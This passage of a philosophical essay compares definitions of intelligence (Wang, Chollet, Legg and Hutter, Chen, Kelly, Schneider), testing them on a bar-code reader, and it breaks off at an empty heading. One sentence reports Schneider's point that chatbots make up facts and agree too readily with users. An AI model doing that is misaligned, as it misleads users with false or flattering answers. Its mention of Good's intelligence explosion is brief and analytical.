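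The disagreement is about whether there is always a fact about what a person means. Suppose someone moves Jones, without telling him, to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species. When Jones sees one, he may wrongly believe that he sees a horse, or rightly believe that he sees one of the local animals. Dennett's opponents think there is a fact about which of these he believes, however hard it may be to discover. Dennett thought there might be no such fact, just as there is no deeper fact about what state Q means on the detector's first day in Panama.

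Like the coin detector, a bar-code reader can be moved to a place where its states indicate different things. If a library buys an old reader from a shop and prints the same kind of pattern on borrowers' cards, a state that used to indicate a tin of soup will indicate a person. This weakens one argument for the thin view, that the reader has information of its own because, unlike a river, it can make mistakes. The reader makes mistakes only by a standard that its users set and can change without altering the reader. If Dennett is right, the same is true of people, so lack of meaning doesn't separate the reader from them. There would still be a large difference of degree, because a person's beliefs about soup are connected with thousands of others, about hunger, tins and kitchens, and few reinterpretations fit them all, whereas almost any catalogue of a hundred billion things would fit the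 reader's digits.

### Learning, and what the reader knew at the start

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it faces. The system must be finite. It must work in real time, where tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer is worth less. It must also be open, so that people can tell it anything or ask anything of it in a form it can accept. A system adapts by using past experience to predict new situations and by using its limited time well. Wang counts the attempt as adaptation even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse.

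A bar-code reader is finite, and labels can arrive at any moment, but it is not open to new tasks. It has a complete procedure for its one task and ample time to carry it out. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", rather than being unable to solve problems. He identifies this kind of ability with instinct in animals and computation in computers, and the reader is a very pure example of it. This need not be a defect, because instinct is simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a stable environment. Bar codes suit an unintelligent device because their designers made the environment stable by giving each digit a fixed pattern and every label the same marks at its ends.

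Wang has practical reasons for excluding conventional computers. He wants a working definition to stay close to ordinary usage, to be exact and simple, and to guide research, requirements he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A definition that counts a sorting program as intelligent departs from ordinary usage and makes AI another name for computer science. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford accepted this consequence in 1995, counting all of computer science as part of AI. Wang regards working definitions as better or worse for their purpose, and none as the correct one. A biologist who compares cells with machines, as Levin does, could therefore have good reason to choose a definition that includes the bar-code reader.

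In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) offers a formula that equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring skills. He distinguishes intelligence from skill because developers can produce skill by building the necessary knowledge into a system or supplying unlimited training data. He describes a table that responds to each new situation with the action stored for the most similar old one. With enough examples, it could master any video game, although it has almost no ability to generalise.

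In simplified form, each task contributes the following amount to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet averages this over a range of tasks and over the courses of training that lead to success, weighting each task by how much we value skill at it. He measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the fraction of this program's information that the system contains before training. Experience is the amount of new and relevant information that the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the program's information that is still missing from the initial system and the simplest program that would have handled every training example perfectly, taken together.

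A bar-code reader contains its whole decoding program when it leaves the factory. Its prior knowledge is therefore 1, its experience is 0, and its generalisation difficulty is 0, because it has nothing left to work out. If we set perfect skill at 1, the formula gives 1 × 0 / (1 + 0) = 0. An imaginary device that reached the same skill by starting with a fifth of the program, getting two fifths from examples and generalising to the other two fifths would score 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. Making the reader faster, or programming it at the factory to read a thousand other codes, would leave its score at zero.

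By Chollet's formula, the bar-code reader that learns which noise threshold to try first is still not intelligent, as long as future labels resemble past ones. If the simplest program that suited the training cases also suits the later ones, generalisation difficulty is zero, and so is the score. On this measure, learning counts towards intelligence only if it helps the system handle cases unlike those it has met, because a large enough memory can replace any other kind of learning.

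Chollet presents his definition of intelligence as a useful one, not the one true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a later commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient acquisition of skills is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. A retired judge who gives shrewd advice from forty years' experience seems to be using her intelligence, not just showing that she once had some, but Chollet's formula counts only her acquisition of the skill, not her use of it.

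### The intelligence of the designers

In *Automated intelligence is not AI*, Katja Grace (2020) questions the assumption that whatever takes over human mental work must be AI. Someone toasting bread at a fire watches it, judges how brown it is and adjusts, whereas a toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat source for the right time. People clean an oven by identifying the dirt and planning how to remove it, but a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. A cook who carves a chocolate rabbit has to know what rabbits look like. A mould contains that knowledge in its shape, but nobody would call the mould artificial intelligence.

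Grace's explanation for the pattern is that people usually have some flexible intelligence to spare, because it is useful for so many things, whereas an inflexible tool that does exactly the right thing takes effort to devise. If a problem keeps recurring, the effort becomes worthwhile, and the tool frees the intelligence for something else. People could always have made toast without judgement, by leaving many slices at different distances from the fire and eating the good one, but this would have wasted bread, which was scarcer than intelligence.

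A cashier who recognises a tin of soup and remembers its price uses vision, memory and perhaps reading. Shops removed the need for this by putting a mark on every tin, rather than by building a machine that recognises soup. Grace's example of an orange juice dispenser is similar. Its button works only when the glass is in a narrow range of positions, so the machine never has to find the glass. Much of the ingenuity in bar-code reading is in the label, which is only ink. Chollet makes the point more generally and more severely, comparing a hand-written program to a written proof and concluding that the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper.

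Unlike the mould, a bar-code reader does some of its work at the moment of use. The mould makes the same rabbit every time, while the reader's output depends on the label, and it tries another threshold after a bad scan. If intelligence depends on how much of the work a system does when it is used and how much somebody did beforehand, it comes in degrees, and the reader has a little while the mould has none. To conclude that the reader has none, a critic must also claim that carrying out somebody else's procedure never counts as intelligence, however long the procedure is. That claim is harder to defend, because a pupil doing long division also carries out somebody else's procedure.

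### Four hard cases

Definitions that agree about the bar-code reader often disagree about other things.

| | Does more than replay stored answers (Block) | Has meaning of its own (Searle) | Adapts to new situations (Wang, Chollet) | Solves the problem at the time (Grace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-code reader | Yes, by a simple rule | No | No | Slightly |
| Calculator | Yes, by a simple rule | No | No | Slightly |
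| Insect | Yes | Unclear | In some tasks | Partly |
| Person who forms no new memories | Yes | Yes | For minutes at a time | Yes |
| Language model with fixed weights | Yes | No | Within a conversation | Partly |

Each definition discussed here gives the same result for a calculator as for a bar-code reader. Daily Philosophy's *Can Machines Think?* uses the calculator to challenge the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition of AI, which, like Minsky's, covers machines that perform tasks that require intelligence in people. Adding two numbers and giving change both require intelligence in people, but the article says it is wrong to call calculators and vending machines intelligent. Defenders of the thin view can disagree, but they can't count the bar-code reader as intelligent and exclude the calculator, which does harder arithmetic.

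The criteria lead to different verdicts on insects. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a paralysed cricket at the entrance of her burrow while she went in to inspect it. He moved the cricket a little way off about forty times, and each time she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. Wasps from another colony gave up the routine after a few trials. A honeybee also learns within a few visits which colour of flower contains nectar. On Wang's definition, then, an insect is unintelligent in what it does by instinct and intelligent in what it learns, so the question has to be about particular abilities rather than the whole animal. Searle ascribes mental states to apes, monkeys and dogs because we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because they are made of the same sort of stuff as we are, with eyes, noses and skin. These reasons also apply to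 a wasp, but less strongly.

A definition of intelligence should require adaptation to new problems, whether or not the learning lasts. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation and scored above average on an IQ test, but he forgot the people he met soon after they left. A definition that required lasting learning would come close to denying that he was intelligent, which is absurd. He could still learn some skills. With practice he became better at tracing a shape that he saw only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising. But someone who lost this ability as well could still work out a new puzzle in five minutes, and we would still call them intelligent. Chollet's framework allows for intelligence without lasting learning, since he treats a real test as one in which the whole system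 keeps adapting to the task.

A language model with fixed weights resembles this person. Its weights are the numbers that developers adjust during training, and they usually do not change while people use the model. But if a user explains the rules of an invented game, the model can often apply them to new positions for the rest of the conversation, although none of this is kept afterwards unless someone saves the text. A bar-code reader can do far less. The model also comes close to what Wang means by openness, because people can give it almost any task in words. But he would object to the separation of learning from use. He criticises systems in which a learning algorithm produces a finished model, because he thinks real learning goes on in every part of a system all the time.

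The model's score on Chollet's measure depends on what we treat as the intelligent system. If it is the training process, the finished model is what Chollet calls a skill program, a frozen version of what the process has learned, and the credit goes to the process. If it is the finished model together with the current conversation, the model's weights count as prior knowledge. The model can then score above zero, but any knowledge of similar games already in its weights lowers its score. The same choice applies to the bar-code reader. The engineers who designed it acquired a skill efficiently, and the reader is the frozen result. Unlike the model, however, the reader always scores zero when assessed on its own.

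Block's test also gives the model a mixed result. The model cannot store a reply to every possible conversation because there are too many, which is also why Block's own machine could not be built. But it learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, and to the degree that its answers echo that writing, they are weak evidence of its own intelligence. For Searle these details are irrelevant, because he holds that running a program is never enough for understanding. His criterion puts both the model and the bar-code reader at zero, even though the model can explain his argument.

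### Character recognition and the rising bar

A defender of the bar-code reader may suspect that no machine would ever satisfy these critics. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Wang repeats an old joke that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The textbook writers Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight similarly defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. Daily Philosophy points out that under this definition chess would no longer count as AI, and a machine that digested food would be a worthy goal for the field.

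Optical character recognition is a good test of the complaint because, like bar-code reading, it turns a pattern of dark and light into a string of characters. Some early systems relied on typefaces such as OCR-A, which, like bar codes, were designed to be easy for machines to read. Later systems could read ordinary print and then handwriting, often after training on examples. Researchers used to treat character recognition as an AI problem. Now that phones and office scanners do it routinely, many people no longer call it AI, although the machines have become much better at it.

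Chollet thinks that the critics were right to withhold the word "intelligent", and that people's expectations had been mistaken. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have learned many other things instead. A machine can play well without that ability. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed what chess involves in people, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a program would need all of these. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, its builders had learned how to make a chess program but little about human thought. On this account, people discovered that a skill they had taken as proof of general ability does not prove it in a machine, and they had not raised the standard for intelligence. The same explanation applies to character recognition.

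This defence is open only to critics who, like Wang and Chollet, state their standard before a machine meets it. Chollet also published a set of puzzles, ARC, to measure the ability he describes. After AI models began to score highly on it, the organisers released harder versions, which a suspicious observer could call raising the standard again. Searle cannot be raising his standard, because he never set one that performance could meet. But that means no improvement in a program could count as evidence against him.

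The use of "AI" may change for reasons unrelated to whether a system is intelligent. As Wang notes, the everyday meaning of the term is more or less whatever AI researchers have been doing, and researchers leave a problem once they have solved it. Character recognition could lose the label for that reason alone. The complaint that critics downgrade a human accomplishment once a machine manages it hardly applies to the bar-code reader, because reading bars was never a human accomplishment. Engineers invented the task and the machine together.

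## The case for a single scale of intelligence

Most people would say that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a mouse and that a human is more intelligent than a chimpanzee, without needing a definition of intelligence or a test. This agreement is the informal case for a single scale, because it would be surprising if the word "intelligence" referred only to a loose mixture of unrelated abilities.

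### From the mouse to Einstein and beyond

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, extended this line past humans in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). People deal only with other people in everyday life, so they imagine a scale that runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky's diagram puts the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left-hand end, and the line continues right, towards minds that nobody has built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew much the same line in *Superintelligence* (2014).

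Yudkowsky placed the idiot close to Einstein because their brains have the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thought a chimpanzee could not tell the two apart. One reader commented on the post that a mouse has all three structures too, so the same argument would put the mouse next to Einstein. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far to the right.

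Another reader made the more basic objection that agreeing on the order of the points doesn't supply a unit for measuring the gaps between them. Einstein may be 20% more intelligent than the reader, or three times as intelligent, or ten times, depending on the scale. Suppose the mouse scores 1, the chimpanzee 10, the idiot 1,000 and Einstein 10,000. The gap between the two people is then 9,000 and the gap between the chimpanzee and the idiot is only 990, which fits Hofstadter's view. If we replace each score with its base-ten logarithm, the scores become 0, 1, 3 and 4. The gap between the two people is now half the gap between the chimpanzee and the idiot, which fits Yudkowsky's view. Both sets of scores keep the agreed order, so the two men had no real disagreement until someone defined a unit.

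A defender of the single scale can reply that people ranked things as hotter and colder long before they had thermometers, and that units came later. One attempt at a unit for minds is Robert Freitas's "sentience quotient", the logarithm of the number of bits a brain processes each second per kilogram of its mass. Human beings score about 13, and the physical maximum is about 50. However, a Josephson junction, a tiny superconducting switch, scores about 23. Like Choi's intelligence density, the quotient measures a kind of efficiency, and a very simple device can be efficient.

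### What an intelligence explosion needs

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good made an argument about the part of the scale above human intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

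The word "explosion" suggests a quantity that grows faster and faster. Suppose that four successive machines, released a year apart, score 100, 200, 400 and 800. If the scores only give an order, we can just as well score the same machines 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the growth then looks steady instead of explosive. A claim about the speed of growth therefore needs at least an interval scale, on which the size of a difference is meaningful.

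Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because it can measure progress in time. If a machine takes twelve months to design its successor, the successor takes six months to design the next, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before, then any number of generations can appear within two years. This only requires ranking the machines by their ability to design machines. Good's comparison with people doesn't need a single scale either, since a machine that surpasses everybody at everything ranks above them however we weight the different abilities. Refuting the single scale would therefore undermine the usual picture of an explosion without showing that an explosion is impossible. But that picture obscures the question of whether machines that became better at designing machines would also become better at other things, such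 as persuasion or biology.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) provided the definition and the number that the informal line lacks. They condensed a collection of experts' definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed this mathematically. They did not want a measure like IQ, which compares a person with a group, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the group would change with every advance in technology.

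In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward conveys the goal without language, as a biscuit does for a dog. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but another guess may be better if they are biased, which an agent can learn by keeping count of the results.

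The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, a rule that picks each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward |
| E | All the environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
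| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment |
| K(μ) | The environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The program that describes an environment has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The weights add up to at most 1, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

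Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. People already score better on intelligence tests by following this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. A very complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

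To see whether the measure gives sensible results, Legg and Hutter compared some simple agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. A basic learner, which records how much reward each action has earned after each observation, ranks higher. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record so far, and otherwise it picks one at random. Unlike a learner with a longer memory, it can't learn to alternate between two actions, because it doesn't connect an action with the previous one.

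Neither learner plans ahead, so both miss out on reward in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward every turn, while climbing gives none but leads to a large reward on the way down. One turn of climbing and one of sliding together give more than five times the reward of two turns of rest. An agent that always takes the best immediate reward climbs only when it acts at random, whereas one that looks two turns ahead climbs on purpose and so ranks higher. AIXI ranks highest of all, but it is an ideal agent that weighs every possible environment and every possible future, and no computer could run it.

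The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below the basic learner. It does extremely well at chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. The bar-code reader ranks below the basic learner for the same reason, and it may score little better than an agent that acts by tossing coins. In an environment that rewards every change of action, the coin-tosser gets about half the available reward, while a reader with no label in front of it gets none because it keeps reporting nothing. In an environment that rewards repetition, the reader gets all the reward and the coin-tosser again gets about half.

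Some environments reward the agent whatever it does, so even a stone scores above zero if we count lying still as its action. A positive score is therefore no evidence of intelligence, and the formula has no threshold for deciding whether the bar-code reader is intelligent.

Legg and Hutter judged intelligence only by performance. They replied to Block that an agent with a high score can solve a huge range of problems, and that they did not care whether it used a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They answered Searle's objection in the same way, saying that understanding did not matter for their purpose if it made no difference to performance. They also rejected Wang's view that limited resources should be part of the definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

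### A reader against a learner

An invented example with only three environments shows how the sum works. The agent has to read bar codes in the first, keep a room at a steady temperature in the second, and work out a new rule from examples in the third. A bar-code reader earns the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the other two. A learner earns half the full reward in each of the first two and nine-tenths in the third. We can describe the environments on two reference machines, A and B, which need programs of different lengths.

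| Environment | Reader's reward | Learner's reward | Length on A (bits) | Weight on A | Length on B (bits) | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read codes | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.125 | 5 | 0.03125 |
| Hold a temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.0625 |
| Learn a new rule | 0 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.03125 | 3 | 0.125 |

On machine A, the reader scores 1 × 0.125 = 0.125, slightly more than the learner, which scores 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.0625 + 0.9 × 0.03125, or about 0.122. On machine B, the reader scores only 0.031. The learner scores 0.5 × 0.03125 + 0.5 × 0.0625 + 0.9 × 0.125, or about 0.159, which is about five times as much.

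Neither agent's behavior changed between the two calculations. The ranking reversed because machine A has a short way to describe bar codes, while machine B has a short way to describe learning rules. The choice of machine matters here because each agent does better than the other at some tasks.

This affects how much we can infer from the sensible ranking of simple agents. The learner with a longer memory can exploit every regularity that the basic learner can, and others, so it nearly dominates the basic learner and would rank higher under almost any weights. Deep Blue and the basic learner are each better at something, so their order depends on how little weight chess gets.

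### How much the reference machine matters

Changing the reference machine has a limited effect on scores, because any such machine can simulate any other with a suitable translation program. The complexity of an environment can therefore differ between two machines by no more than the length of the translator. In the example, the difference is at most two bits. This can raise or lower an agent's score by at most a factor of four and change the ratio between two agents' scores by at most a factor of sixteen, so an agent that scores more than sixteen times as high as another would still score higher.

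This protection is weaker than it sounds. Even if the translators are only 100 bits long, which is less than this sentence takes to store, the ratio between two scores can change by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Since no score exceeds 1, an agent's lead is safe only if its rival scores below about 10⁻⁶⁰.

Hutter later proved a much more damaging result with Jan Leike, in a 2015 paper on bad universal priors. A universal prior is a set of weights like the ones in the formula. Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as we like to the maximum. They also showed that AIXI, when it uses the weights of one machine, can score close to the minimum on another. They did this by choosing a machine on which the shortest program describes a dogmatic environment, which rewards an agent as long as it behaves in one prescribed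 way and never rewards it again once it deviates. If the prescribed behaviour is that of a bar-code reader, the reader is almost perfectly intelligent by this measure, while an agent that experiments soon stops receiving rewards.

Legg and Hutter had already admitted that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They replied that we should use a natural one, for example by limiting how many internal states and symbols it has. They found that the order of their simple agents did not change much between natural machines, and they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be small. They also mentioned attempts to identify the simplest machine, but said nobody had found an elegant solution.

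The reply works well against the dogmatic machine, because its designer would have to build the whole procedure for reading bar codes into it. On a machine without that bias, the ten digit patterns and the check-digit rule would take many bits to describe, while a world that rewards repetition or change would take few. A general learner should therefore score higher than the bar-code reader on any natural reference machine. It is much less clear that all natural machines would give the same ranking of two capable agents with different strengths, and those are the pairs we most want a scale to compare. Choosing a reference machine is the same kind of decision as choosing weights for human tasks.

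### No free lunch

Some critics think that no agent can be better than another in general, and they cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem perform equally well on average if we give every possible problem the same weight.

For example, an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the last. If all eight possible strings are equally likely, then after 00, or any other beginning, the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0. An agent that expects patterns to continue and one that expects them to break will therefore each be right half the time.

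Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't give every environment the same weight. If 000 has a shorter description than 001, it gets more weight, so the agent that expects patterns to continue scores higher. They allowed that a more general theorem might limit the score of any agent a computer can run, but they knew of none. They added that if humans exceeded such a limit, human thought would have to involve something that can't be computed.

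Their answer is correct, but the theorem still shows that nobody can rank agents by overall success without assuming that some environments matter more than others. That assumption need not be arbitrary. Days follow nights, dropped cups fall, and an animal that expects such patterns to continue does better than one that doesn't. Most of the worlds in an even average over all possibilities have no pattern to learn. The no-free-lunch result therefore gives us no reason to think that a person and a stone are equally intelligent. But a defender of the single scale has to justify the weights, which for universal intelligence depend on the choice of reference machine.

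### Estimating a number that nobody can compute

No program can compute universal intelligence, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. To be sure that a program is the shortest for its task, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling whether they will ever finish.

Legg and Hutter did not think this was a reason to change their definition, which they compared with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, but nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people apply a long list of statistical tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence that followed a regular pattern and passed them all. AI benchmarks have a similar weakness, since a developer can build a system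 to do well on their particular tasks. The comparison is a good defence of the definition, but a researcher who wants to know which of two systems is more intelligent still needs an estimate.

One way to estimate an agent's intelligence is to generate environments at random, run the agent in each, and weight the results by the length of the program that defines the environment. Another is to go through the programs in order of length, resetting the agent each time so that it cannot learn the order. Either method needs a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed. Leonid Levin's version is computable because it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which excludes programs that never finish. In 2010 Legg described a test of this kind, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, that could run an AI program in more than a thousand environments.

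The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had earlier used Levin's complexity to set puzzles for people. In his C-Test, people had to find the next letter in a series, and he graded each series by its complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and a person must notice two interleaved patterns to find the next letter, g. Legg and Hutter reported that the results for people were intuitively reasonable, but criticised the test because people only observe a series and never have to act. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) describes a wider programme, called universal psychometrics, for evaluating the cognitive abilities of any kind of subject.

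All these estimates give most weight to very small worlds. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a million. One that contains even a simple conversation in English would surely take more than 1,000 bits, so its weight would be below 10⁻³⁰⁰. A sample of environments drawn by weight would in practice never include it. Sampling therefore works only if agents that succeed in small worlds also tend to succeed in complex ones. This might be true of agents with a general ability to learn, and people who do well on one test do tend to do well on others. But the formula does not guarantee the same pattern in other agents.

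The measure might not even reproduce the informal case's starting order of mouse, chimpanzee and human. Legg and Hutter pointed out that much of the human brain is set up to handle information from the human senses. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, and said that only experiments could tell. If a modest algorithm did outscore humans, most people would conclude that the scale was measuring something other than intelligence. So a conflict between the formula and the agreed order would be stronger evidence against the formula.

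### A ranking without weights

Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)*, avoided weights. In each of his tests, one program sets a series of problems and another scores the answers. The agent may try several answers to a problem before asking for the next, and its result is its total score after a given time. One agent is more intelligent than another if, in the long run, it dominates the other across all the tests.

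Smith proved that a certain kind of program does at least as well in the long run as any rival on the same hardware, whatever the test. The program works through all possible rival programs, checks how each would have done on the problems so far, and switches to the best it has found. Since it keeps looking, it eventually finds the rival's own method or something as good. But each extra bit in the rival's program can double the search time, so matching a rival of only 100 bits could take longer than the age of the universe. Smith argued from widely held conjectures about computation that no program can do much better in the worst case.

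The theorem gives some support to the idea of general intelligence, because it shows that being good at one kind of problem need not, in principle, prevent a program from being good at all the others. It does not provide a single scale. Smith's definition puts some agents at the top and ranks one agent above another when it dominates, but it does not rank a chess program against a translation program, or a person against a bar-code reader. Legg and Hutter's weights allow these pairs to be ranked, but the ranking depends on the reference machine.

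### A proposal from 2026

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition under which "more intelligent" means the same thing when we compare two people, two AI systems, or a person with an AI system. Like Wang, Chen uses Carnap's requirements, and examines six existing definitions based on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation to environments, efficient learning and prediction.

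Chen groups Legg and Hutter's definition with those based on adaptation, and objects that such definitions include too much. Some viruses infect several species, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing and high pressure, yet people credit both with little or no intelligence. This objection does not apply to Legg and Hutter's formal measure, because most of its environments are abstract puzzles in which an agent has to learn which actions earn rewards, and a tardigrade's toughness would not help it do that.

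Chen's criticism of David Gamez's proposal is more relevant. Gamez would sum an agent's results over all "umwelts", the different environments in which it might find itself. Chen replies that nobody can list every combination of environment and task, or measure an ability in an environment that nobody has tried. Any actual total will therefore be biased towards the environments that the testers happened to include. For universal intelligence, the weights limit this bias. If the tested environments carry nine-tenths of the total weight, the others can change an agent's score by no more than the remaining tenth. But a tenth is enough to reverse a close ranking, and the limit holds only for one reference machine at a time.

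Chen defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Prediction can be spontaneous, as when someone plans a journey, or reactive, as when someone dodges a truck. The ability to benefit, which Chen calls "gainability", is the ability to think of possible actions and judge how good their results would be. In Chen's example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves oil presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out. Their predictions are equally accurate, but on Chen's account the second person is more intelligent.

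A weather-forecasting system isn't intelligent by this definition because it gains nothing from its forecasts, and the bar-code reader isn't intelligent for the same reason. Chen also denies that the AI agents businesses now use widely are intelligent, arguing that they lack spontaneous prediction or the ability to benefit. That description fits a program that labels photographs better than it fits an agent that makes a plan, checks the results and revises the plan.

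Chen suggests comparing people with machines in simulated worlds where testers control what every participant knows. Testers could ask a laundry robot when best to hang out the clothes and bring them in, then measure how wet the clothes are at the end. This would be a fair and practical test, but it produces two results, and Chen's definition, as it stands, doesn't rank a robot that forecasts better against one that keeps the clothes drier. Combining the two results into a single number requires deciding how much weight to give each.

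## The case against a single scale

Chen's comparison of laundry robots gives two results and no rule for combining them. Critics of the single scale think that comparisons of very different minds usually end this way, because intelligence consists of many abilities and nothing determines how much each one counts. Some conclude only that AI will not pass through a human-like stage as it improves, while others conclude that it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than people.

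### A line of animals

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, the writer Kevin Kelly objected to diagrams like Bostrom's, which treat intelligence as if it were loudness, rising from a small animal to a genius and beyond. Kelly thought intelligence was more like a symphony, which has pitch, melody and tempo as well as loudness.

Kelly argued that if there were a single scale, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale correctly. Zoologists measure many kinds of animal thinking, but he knew of no measure that would produce such a ranking. Some animals also outdo us in particular abilities. According to Kelly, a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, though its mind is dim compared with ours in other ways.

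Kelly also argued from evolution that there is no ladder of intelligence. Every living species comes from an unbroken line of ancestors going back three billion years, so bacteria are as highly evolved as people, and there is no ladder of evolution with humans at the top. His conclusion about intelligence doesn't follow, because equally evolved species can still be ranked on a single scale, as a blue whale and a squirrel can be by weight.

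The line of animals is better evidence, but it shows only that nobody has a measure of intelligence, not that "smarter" is meaningless. Few people would hesitate to rank the gorilla above a clam. Kelly admitted at the end of his essay that he could be wrong and that somebody might discover a universal metric for intelligence, which would be impossible if the idea were meaningless.

Kelly also argued from engineering that minds face the same trade-off as a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs tolerably but none very well. He predicted that machines would exceed us in many ways but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He pointed out that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at everything the person can do physically.

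The trade-off supports a weaker conclusion than he thought. It implies that a general machine will lose to specialised machines, but the general machine could still beat people at everything. A good decathlete loses to the best sprinters and shot-putters, but can still beat nearly all the spectators in all ten events. It is also unclear what counts as one entity. Suppose engineers put a calculator, a chess program and a bar-code reader in one box, with a switch that sends each task to the right part. The box would do every job as well as the specialist does, but it would be larger.

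### Savant systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider makes a more modest claim in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024). She calls an intelligence general if it combines information from different senses and subjects and responds flexibly to new situations. Dogs and octopuses are general intelligences in this sense, and so are chatbots built on large language models. Programs that only play chess or Go are not, and a bar-code reader clearly belongs with them.

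Schneider calls the chatbots "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. They can write ten pages in seconds, but they make up facts, agree too readily with their users and sometimes behave erratically. People have different limits, such as a working memory that holds only about three to seven items at a time.

She contrasts savant systems with "strict AGI", her term for a system whose performance on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Repairing every deficit in a chatbot would not produce strict AGI, because developers would also have to slow the chatbot down and make it forget most of what it had read. Since nobody has a reason to do that, she expects AI could go from savant systems to superintelligence without ever being much like a person. Anyone waiting for a human-like machine as a warning sign might therefore miss the change.

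This could all be true even if there were a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that everyone who climbs a mountain passes three-quarters of its height, but not by the same path. A machine could likewise reach the human level overall while being far better than people at some things and far worse at others. They still reject the linear model, because they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

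An uneven profile of abilities does not refute the single scale. Decathletes have uneven profiles too, and officials still rank them by using an agreed table to convert seconds and metres into points. A different table would change some athletes' rankings, and few people think the official one reveals how athletic people really are. The critics need to show that any method of combining different abilities into one intelligence score would likewise be a convention.

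### Three abilities and their weights

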